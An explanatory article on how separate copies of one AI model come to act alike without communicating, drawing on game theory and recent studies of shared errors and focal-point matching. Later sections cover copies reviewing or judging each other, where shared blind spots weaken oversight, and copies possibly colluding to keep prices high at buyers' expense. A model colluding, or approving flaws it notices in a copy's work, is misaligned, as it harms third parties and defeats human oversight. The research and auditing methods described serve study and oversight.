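# Correlated behaviour among copies of an AI model that do not communicate

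## What does it mean for copies to act alike without communicating?

Correlated behaviour among copies of an AI model is the tendency of separate runs of one trained model to make the same choice, or choices that fit together, without exchanging messages. It now matters in practice because companies run many copies of a single language model at once, for different users and sometimes for competing firms. The correlation can be useful, since two robots that have lost radio contact may head for the same meeting point. It can also do harm when copies make the same mistake or keep a price high at a customer's expense. Researchers study the subject in game theory, the philosophy of rational choice and the biology of cooperation, and they do not always mean the same thing by "copy" or "communicating".

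### What copies share and what they don't

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters, or weights, together with its architecture, the layout of the calculations. The interface through which text goes in and out belongs to the surrounding system.

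A copy, or instance, is one run of a model. All copies have the same weights, but each has its own context, which is everything it has received or read in that run, beginning with the prompt that sets its task. One copy may have a tax return in its context and another a chess problem, and neither has access to the other's context.

Whether copies of an AI model are one agent or many is an open question in law and philosophy. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a home assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. They ask whether the result is one agent, since all the copies started out identical, or eighteen agents with separate tasks and memories. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), instances can share one settled character and still hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. To study correlation, it is enough that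 the copies have the same disposition but different information.

Exact copies meet a stricter standard and are rare in practice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that they would need the same base model, the same quantization (rounding of the weights to save memory), the same software directing the agent and the same prompt.

Even exact copies can give different answers, because language models produce text by sampling. At each step the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, while a low one favours the most likely tokens. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory every run of the same prompt gives the same output.

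Copies of a model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes running one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because a server handles requests in batches whose size depends on other users' traffic. The batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding. When the company's engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical. These tiny differences should matter little for a one-word answer but more for a decision at the end of a long chain of reasoning.

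### A common cause instead of a message

Two events can be correlated without either one influencing the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the example of a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to the example. The food is bad on one night in ten, and each actor then falls ill with probability 0.8. On other nights the probability is 0.1. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.89%, of nights, but they are both ill on (0.1 × 0.64) + (0.9 × 0.01), or 7.3%. The meal explains the whole excess, so anyone who already knows whether the food was bad learns nothing more about one actor's health from hearing about the other's.

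Suppose instead that he catches flu in town and gives it to her on stage. Keeping them apart after dinner would have prevented her from catching it, but it would not have prevented an illness caused by a meal they had both eaten.

Copies of a model can act alike without communicating because they have the same weights and their prompts may share wording. They can also act alike because one has sent another a message. One way to test for communication is to change something that only one copy has read and see whether the other copy's choices shift. If they do, information is somehow passing between the copies.

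Two copies of a model can agree often even when their answers are statistically independent. Suppose a model, given a certain prompt, answers "heads" 90% of the time and "tails" 10%. If two copies draw their answers separately, someone who knows these odds learns nothing about one answer from seeing the other. Still, the two agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, call the probability that two independent draws coincide the agreement rate. For two copies with the same input, it is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible answers.

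An observer who does not know the odds might think it equally likely that the model answers "heads" 90% of the time or "tails" 90% of the time. Before seeing any answer, this observer gives heads a probability of 50%. After seeing one copy answer "heads", the observer gives a probability of 82% that the other copy will do the same. The copies' answers are independent given the model's probabilities, but one answer is evidence about the other for anyone unsure of those probabilities. That arguably includes a copy that is still deciding, since it cannot directly observe its own probabilities.

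A single match proves little. When both actors are ill on the same night, the probability of bad food is about 0.88, so coincidence is still possible. A hard question can also be a common cause, because it makes every model more likely to err. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measures this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in cases where three observers must all interpret the same teammate. Copies of one model err together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. But a statistical model containing only the teammate's difficulty and the language model's accuracy already predicts joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. Most of the association therefore comes from shared difficulty, which remains when a team mixes different models. Isolating the effect of shared weights requires comparing copies with mixed pairs or teams on the same questions.

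### Three small games

Most of the experiments use simple games in which two players choose at the same time. In a matching game, both choose from the same list, and each gets 1 if the choices are the same and 0 if they differ. A game that rewards different choices reverses these payoffs.

Ballestero and colleagues use hiring to show how the second kind could arise in practice. Two firms screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive, and each firm's AI agent can concentrate on either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If the agents concentrate on different documents, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If both concentrate on the same document, they make the same errors and the share falls to 69%.

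The prisoner's dilemma sets private gain against joint gain. Its structure goes back to an experiment in early 1950 in which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two colleagues of the experimenters played the game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners, in which each of two suspects can stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect). Kundu and colleagues use the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. The first number in each cell below is the payoff for the player who chooses the row.

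| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The standard benchmark for all three games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Every game with finitely many players and options has at least one if players may choose at random.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, because defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does. Each then gets 1 point, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. The matching game has too many equilibria. With *n* options there are *n* ways to match, and the payoffs don't favour any of them. A player who picks at random matches with probability 1/*n*, or about 4% for the letters of the alphabet. In the differing game, a random choice succeeds with probability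 (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 96% for the same letters.

For copies, matching can be easier than differing, although by this reasoning it should be harder. Ballestero and colleagues show that the expected payoff equals the agreement rate in the matching game and one minus the agreement rate in the differing game. Two copies with identical inputs and no randomness would therefore always score 1 in the matching game and 0 in the differing game.

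### Three routes to the same choice

Suppose two copies are each asked to name a city, and both answer "Paris". They may have had no reason to match. If so, their shared weights make "Paris" the likely answer, and each copy would have given it without a partner. Researchers can measure this default agreement by asking the question with no reward for matching.

A copy may also answer "Paris" because it expects its partner to say it. Paris is then a focal point, an option that stands out enough for separate agents to choose it without talking. To show that copies match on purpose, an experiment must show that their agreement changes when the incentive does. Ballestero and colleagues tested this by putting 12 open-ended questions to 16 models, 50 times each, in three versions: one that asked only for a valid answer, one that rewarded matching another language model's answer and one that rewarded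 differing from it. Habit is present in all three, so a difference between them suggests strategy. The comparison was flawed because only the versions with a reward told the model to think thoroughly, but the results held when the researchers reran the plain version with that instruction added.

Neither habit nor prediction gives a copy a reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. A copy earns more by defecting whether it predicts that the other player will cooperate (3 against 2) or defect (1 against 0). To cooperate because the other player is a copy, it must also think, roughly, that the other player is reasoning the same way and will reach the same conclusion, so that the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality, and whether it is sound reasoning is disputed. To detect it, an experimenter has to hold the payoffs fixed and vary what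 the prompt says about the other player. Kundu and colleagues do this with a similarity score from 0 to 100%, and they compare the results with runs whose prompts don't mention similarity. Without such a baseline, an experimenter couldn't distinguish a general tendency to cooperate from cooperation because the other player is a copy.

The different routes to similar behaviour are easy to confuse. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested thirteen models in several kinds of game and told every copy that its counterparts were running the same model. They rotated the order of the options so that a habit of choosing the first one would not be mistaken for coordination. But because they told every copy about its counterparts, we can't tell from a score above the Nash benchmark whether that information had any effect. Other shared habits could produce the same score.

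### How strict is "no communication"?

In the strict sense, copies do not communicate when each makes one choice, sees no history and has nowhere to leave information for another copy or find information from one. Sinishaw and colleagues meet this standard by using a single round of simultaneous moves, with separate contexts, independent random draws and no channel between copies. So do Ballestero and colleagues, who sampled every answer with no shared context or memory. If copies act alike under these conditions, the cause must be something they had in common beforehand.

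Many studies use the phrase more loosely. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five commercial models each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against itself. The players exchanged no messages, but from the second round on both saw all the earlier moves. A move can reward, punish or signal, and it sets a precedent for later choices. Prices work in much the same way among sellers who watch each other, as do web pages that one agent edits and another reads.

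*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) shows how much a shared store can matter. The agents could all write to the same store, but they were not told to collaborate or that the store was shared. They succeeded jointly in 49 of 50 trials in one version of the software and 47 of 50 in the other. When the experimenters made the store private without changing the interface, joint success fell to 0 of 50 in both versions. Without that control, readers could have attributed the whole effect to the agents' identical weights. A claim that copies coordinated "without communicating" therefore depends on whether someone checked for traces the copies left in places they shared.

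### When likeness becomes collusion

Collusion here means coordinated conduct that benefits the agents and either breaks a rule or harms a third party. The second half of the definition is needed because game theorists use "cooperation" for whatever serves the players. In Tucker's story, two prisoners who cooperate with each other frustrate a prosecutor. In one of the games that Kundu and colleagues use, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the higher price must match the lower one and loses customers to the other seller. Step-by-step reasoning leads both to choose 2, though both would rather stay at 5. Cooperating in this game means keeping the price high at the buyer's expense. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

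The boundary between acting alike and colluding is contested, mainly over whether collusion requires an agreement, for which the law has its own tests. Suppose two copies working for rival sellers both charge 5, so the buyer pays 5 whatever the reason. If the weights simply make each copy likely to choose 5, neither has adjusted to the other, and "coordinated" seems too strong a word. If each charges 5 because it expects the other to do so, the word fits better, though the copies still haven't agreed to anything.

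## How similar are two copies' answers when nothing rewards a match?

The model's probabilities for each answer determine how often two copies with the same prompt agree, whether or not either has a reason to match. Suppose a model answers a question with A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The agreement rate is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.54. If the copies have different prompts, the agreement rate is the sum of the products of their probabilities for each answer. If the second prompt swapped the probabilities of A and B, the rate would fall to 0.14 + 0.14 + 0.01, or 0.29.

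Temperature changes the agreement rate by changing the probabilities. For a one-token answer, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

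As temperature approaches zero, the agreement rate approaches 1. At very high temperatures it approaches one third, the rate for three equally likely answers. Longer answers follow the formula less closely, because temperature acts on every token, including any reasoning before the answer. But agreement still falls as temperature rises. When Ballestero and colleagues ran ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures available, copies agreed more at the lowest.

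Their questions with no reward for matching, such as naming a city or a colour, give the default level of agreement. Two copies of a model gave the same answer 58% of the time on average, compared with 14% for two people. The rate for copies ranged from 28% for a small DeepSeek model to 92% for Google's Gemma3-27B. Pairs of different models still agreed 36% of the time, so much of the agreement between copies doesn't require identical weights. In the 14 models still available for a rerun, an instruction to think thoroughly lowered agreement between copies from 57% to 45%.

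### Independent draws, correlated answers

If someone is unsure of a model's probabilities, one copy's answer is evidence about another's. The evidence is strongest when the possible models differ completely. Suppose a company runs one of two models without telling customers which. One always answers A and the other always answers B. A customer who thinks the two models equally likely gives each copy a 50% chance of answering A, but after seeing one copy answer A can be sure that every other copy will too. For this customer, the probability that two copies both answer A is one half, compared with one quarter if their answers were independent.

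Statisticians call this conditional independence. The answers are correlated for an observer who doesn't know which model produced them, but independent once the model is known. The size of the correlation depends on how much *p*, the probability of answering A, varies across the possible models. It equals the variance of *p* divided by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the observer's average estimate of *p*. In the example it is 0.25/0.25, or 1. If the two models answered A 90% and 10% of the time, it would be 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. If both answered A 70% of the time, it would be zero, even though copies would still agree often.

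Someone who doesn't know which questions a model gets wrong can learn a lot about other copies' answers from one copy's mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models, about 350 per model and question, and measured errors in powers of ten. On any single question, the copies behaved as independent draws. Knowing that one copy's estimate was above its model's average for that question barely helped predict another copy's estimate (the correlations ran from −0.01 to 0.03). Across questions, the errors of two copies of one model correlated at 0.906, because the model's average answer was often far from the truth and every copy shared that error. For two different models, the correlation was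 0.591.

Such a correlation makes combining many copies' answers much less useful. If the errors of *N* answers correlate at ρ, the answers are together as accurate as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Thirty copies at 0.906 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty draws from different models at 0.591 are equivalent to about 1.65. Teams of thirty copies reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy. Fortuna and Bertalanič estimate that the reduction would have been 74–79% if each model's errors had centred on the right answer. Raising the temperature changed team error by about 1% at most, presumably because it scattered the answers around the same wrong centre. All 15 models were small by current standards (3 to 72 billion parameters), so the exact figures may not apply to the largest models.

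Copies can have hidden common causes other than their weights. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that one model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali found no detectable pattern when answers were drawn independently, but one appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Copies that a company starts from one template may be linked in this way too.

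### The same wrong answers

Accurate models often agree because they are both right. To remove that effect, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted only the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they shared neither.

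These comparisons are between different models, so they only suggest what to expect of copies. The closest case is a pair of Llama models, one of which extends the other to handle images. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because examiners write wrong options to be tempting, and people who miss a question probably tend to choose the same one too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often an attractive one. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

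*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) roughly compares AI models with human forecasters. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among humans. The size of the gap is uncertain because the humans answered different questions, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. However, difficult questions alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

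### Open-ended answers

Copies of a model can give similar answers even to questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

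Two essays on the same topic resemble each other even when they disagree, so a high similarity score doesn't always mean that two models had the same idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models. They found that different ideas in answer to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge somewhat, but less than the similarity scores indicated.

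A count of ideas is easier to interpret than a similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of the original responses. Two random metaphors from the newer set would both contain a river about 65% of the time (0.805²). This overlap may reflect human writing as much as the models themselves, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

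Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests, which asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, chains of associated words and ten unrelated words. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even when the researchers kept only one model from each family. A system prompt that encouraged creativity made the models' answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than the people's. I expect answers from copies of a single model to be at least as alike as those from different models, although the study didn't test that.

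### When the prompts differ

In practice, copies rarely have identical prompts, and the evidence on how similar their answers remain when the prompt changes is less complete. Fortuna and Bertalanič provide one of the more direct measurements, partly by accident, because some of their runs used an older version of the instructions. In the six models affected, differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the variance in errors. In the typical model, about 90% of the variance came from error shared by all of the model's answers to a question.

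*SynthAVE* (2026) reports something similar for a panel of 21 AI judges that checked labels for online shopping data. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A new prompt added little independent evidence compared with a new family, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

Larger changes to the prompt reduce agreement between copies more. Ballestero and colleagues lowered agreement by telling each copy to play a person with a particular age, occupation and education, taken from their human participants. Personas may not make copies' answers as varied as people's, however. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), people's answers varied more than the models' under every cultural persona tested. Rewording a request has less effect than assigning a persona. Jiang and colleagues found word-for-word overlaps between responses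 to paraphrases of the same request.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether a better prompt can spread the answers out by changing the wording for all copies at once. Among responses that a model could assign to an idea, the share giving the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the share of responses that the model couldn't assign roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so it is doubtful that the rewordings produced more distinct ideas. None of these experiments gave copies the long, unrelated contexts that they would build up over a day of separate work.

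### When a copy reviews a copy

Shared errors matter most when one copy is supposed to catch another's mistakes. A reviewer is useful only if it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures this as "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers. If the reviewer also accepts half of the wrong ones, 73% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 13 percentage points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain shrinks to about 3 points.

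Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers and the largest when the reviewer came from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their relatives. This may be because related models share blind spots, or because newer models already check their work while solving, which leaves less for a second check to find. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

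The evidence from code review is more mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. Of the errors found by at least one of two reviews, both reviews found 52.2% when the same model did both, and 37–46% when different models did them. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from a more capable reviewer as much as from a different one.

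In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both directions on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the draft but couldn't run it, and wrote the final program. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
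| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own programs, since it repaired three and broke three others. GPT-5.5 gained almost 13 points from reviewing itself, so a copy can catch mistakes that another copy made, though some of the gain may come from having a second try. A different reviewer made Claude's programs worse, because different blind spots are little help if the reviewer is also weaker.

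A copy can catch such mistakes partly because reviewing is a different task with a different prompt. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers used a theorem prover to confirm security flaws in code that models had written, then asked each model to review its own flawed code. The models identified 70 of the 89 cases as vulnerable, so they knew enough to recognise most of the flaws they had written. A second copy would probably miss the other 19 too.

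### Judges that favour similar models

The problem extends to models that grade other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of two models by taking their average agreement rate over many questions, subtracting the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, and dividing by the largest possible difference. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.71.

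Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. Accuracy explained part of this, but similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Qwen2.5-7B did worse than Llama on the multiple-choice version, scoring 41% to Llama's 51%. The researchers also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

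A judge can overrate a related model without recognising it. If the judge would make the same mistake, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used the judges' own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Newer work suggests that true favouritism is smaller and less uniform than such results might imply. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that judges make more errors on hard questions, which they also tend to answer wrongly themselves. It therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the difference as self-preference. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4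 were modestly more lenient towards responses from their own model family, after controls for each judge's strictness and each model's quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that some judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked their own output down.

Adding judges does little to reduce errors they share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on a panel were wrong about 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

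### Why a blind spot can look like collusion

Suppose one copy of a model writes a piece of work and another reviews it. Each copy overlooks 95% of flaws of one particular kind, which makes up a fifth of all flaws, and 5% of the rest, so each overlooks 23% overall. If their oversights were independent, both copies would overlook about 5% of all flaws (0.23²). In fact both overlook 18%, nearly all of them of the one kind. To an auditor who assumed independence, the reviewer would seem to be letting through exactly the flaws that the writer left in.

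When a copy reviewing another copy's work misses flaws because both share a blind spot, neither has adjusted to the other, and the reviewer would have missed the same flaws in a stranger's work. Deliberate collusion would require the reviewer to notice a flaw and approve the work anyway. An auditor can check for a blind spot by planting the same flaws in work by a person or an unrelated model. If the reviewer misses them just as often, the auditor need not suppose that it was protecting a copy. If it misses more of them in a copy's work, authorship matters, but that doesn't establish intent, because the reviewer may find familiar reasoning more convincing.

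## Can copies match, or avoid matching, on purpose?

People can often match each other's choices without talking, as the economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people who want to meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower, because it stands out and each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an option a focal point. In another of his examples, two players win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". Most players say "heads", so they match far more often than the half of the time they would if they chose at random.

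*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) separated deliberate matching from shared habit. One group of people was asked only for an answer, while another was rewarded for giving the same answer as a partner. The second group agreed more often, so its members must have been taking each other into account.

Researchers distinguish several kinds of salience that players can use to match without communicating. An option has primary salience for a player if it is the first to come to mind. It has secondary salience if the player expects it to come to the other player's mind first. It has Schelling salience if it is the natural choice for anyone trying to match, even if few people would otherwise think of it first.

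### Matching and differing for a reward

Ballestero and colleagues based their experiment with 16 models on this design and added the version that rewards different answers. They collected the data in November 2025, so the models are now at least a year old. For comparison, 301 people in the United States each answered all 12 questions in one version and could earn a one-dollar bonus. The models received no money, but their prompt described a reward and called the other player "another LLM". The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

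| | No reward for matching | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies matched more often when given an incentive to match and less often when given an incentive to differ. They were much better than people at matching but much worse at differing. A pair of different models is arguably a fairer comparison with two strangers, who are not copies of each other either. These pairs still matched more often than people did, but they came much closer to people at differing. Most of the copies' trouble with differing therefore comes from having the same weights.

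The table probably understates how much the reward for matching changed the models' behaviour. The 14 models included in the rerun, which instructed them to think thoroughly, agreed about 73% of the time when matching was rewarded. That is 28 percentage points above their 45% agreement rate in the rerun, but only 16 points above their original rate.

Averages hide some large differences between models. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 agreed less when matching was rewarded than when it wasn't. Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement fell from 89% to 79%, perhaps because the instruction to think disrupted a strong habit. The incentive seems to have had no effect on Gemma3-27B, whose copies agreed 92% of the time when matching was rewarded and 93% when differing was. Agreement between copies of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model doubled from 37% to 74% when matching was rewarded.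 Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best at both tasks, with 85% agreement when matching was rewarded and 12% when differing was. No model was as good as people at differing.

The specific answers are stronger evidence of strategy than the averages. When nothing rewarded a match, 37% of the models' numbers were 7, 33% were 42 and only 6% were 1. With a reward for matching, 79% were 1. Among letters, "e", the most common in English text, rose from 8% to 50%. If the models had only been following their habits more closely, they would have said 7 or 42 more often, but they switched to a number that stands out for a different reason.

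People also used clues that the models lacked. When matching was rewarded, 36% of people named November, compared with 11% when it wasn't. This was presumably because the researchers had recruited them on 24 November. The models had no shared date to rely on and mostly chose January.

The models' written reasoning changed more than their choices. Another model classified the reasoning by the strategy it expressed. Reasoning suited to matching became 68 percentage points more common when matching was rewarded, but agreement rose by only 14 points. When differing was rewarded, the reasoning shifted by 68 points and the choices by 31. So models often wrote down a sensible strategy and then failed to carry it out. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answer, and some of the models provided only summaries of theirs.

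Choosing the same name can matter when copies share a place to store text. In *More than Independent* (2026), two copies using an empty wiki can find each other's notes only if both pick the same page title.

### Where models and people look for a focal point

A focal point only works if both players notice it, and models don't always notice the same ones people do. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked the models either to pick any answer, to guess what a partner would pick, or to coordinate with the partner. For the main comparison with people, they pooled results from seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

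When the instruction was simply to pick, the models agreed more than people did. Their advantage shrank when the instruction was to guess or coordinate. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. There, GPT-oss-120B tended to choose options that were central in some way, whereas people used a wider range of cues, including cultural ones. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised the models' agreement to the human level or above. Asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect, which suggests that the models had learned the relevant associations but didn't use them unless the prompt pointed to culture.

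More reasoning did not help and sometimes made things worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. The first option is a good focal point when two copies have the same list, but the researchers had shuffled the options, so it could be a different answer for each copy. The open-ended questions that Ballestero and colleagues used avoid this problem because they contain no list.

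These results come from a mixture of models, so they understate what copies can do. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family agreed with each other substantially more than models in the mixture did.

### Why identical agents struggle to differ

Suppose two copies have the same prompt and must choose different options from a list of *K*. Nothing distinguishes the copies, so the probability of choosing a given option is the same for both. They are least likely to match when all the options are equally likely, and even then they match with probability 1/*K*. Their chance of success is therefore at most 1 − 1/*K*. With two options, that limit is 50%, however capable the model is.

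The limit is stricter for larger groups. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that *N* identical agents choosing among *K* options all choose different ones with probability at most (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*)…(1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*). For five copies and ten options, this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30%. Matching has no such limit, because identical agents can always match by putting all their probability on one option.

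Copies can't avoid matching by predicting each other's choices. A copy may reason that its partner will take the red ball, so it should take the blue one. But the partner reasons the same way and also takes blue. If both anticipate this, both switch back to red. Identical agents can therefore differ only by chance or by using something that distinguishes them, such as a name, a position or information that only one of them has.

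Language models are poor at using random choice to avoid matching. When they were rewarded for giving different answers and could name any positive number, their most common choice was still 7, at 15%. To test whether the models were short of answers, Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 of them to list 100 valid answers (or all of them, for months and letters) and then choose one at random. The models filled the lists easily. Copies then matched 12% of the time, down from 26% when the same models were rewarded for differing but not asked to make a list. Perfectly even random choices would have matched only about 2% of the time.

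A higher temperature also helped copies to differ, but it made them worse at matching. Even at the highest setting, people were still better than the copies at differing. Adjusting the temperature is therefore not enough for someone who deploys several copies on a mixture of tasks, some that require matching and some that require differing.

Another remedy is to make the copies less alike. Pairs of different models agreed only 8% of the time when they were rewarded for differing. Giving copies personas brought their results closer to those of humans but did not make them equal. On average across all pairs of models, personas hurt matching and did not help differing, presumably because different models already had different habits.

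### Using a label to divide the work

Copies can avoid collisions entirely by using a difference that both know about, whereas different habits reduce collisions only by luck. Suppose one copy's prompt calls it Agent 1 and the other's calls it Agent 2. If both adopt the rule that Agent 1 takes the first item in alphabetical order and Agent 2 takes the second, they will never collide. They still have to arrive at the same rule, but that is a matching problem, which copies are good at.

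Yuan and colleagues showed that a label on its own is not enough, using a game in which two copies must clear eight coloured balls from a table within ten steps. In one version, a copy removes a ball only if the other copy chooses a different one. In the other, a ball disappears only if both copies choose it in the same step. The copies can't exchange messages, but they see what happened in earlier steps, so they have more information than players in a one-shot game.

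At temperature zero, the copies never completed the version that required different choices. They picked the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Naming one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because neither name indicates which copy should take which ball.

Raising the temperature made the copies choose differently on some steps, but not reliably. Random choice should have been enough in this version, since two players choosing evenly at random among the remaining balls would clear the table in 5.7 steps on average and finish within ten steps about 98% of the time. The copies' choices must therefore have been far from even. In the version that requires the same choice, choosing at random would almost certainly fail, because it would take 36 steps on average.

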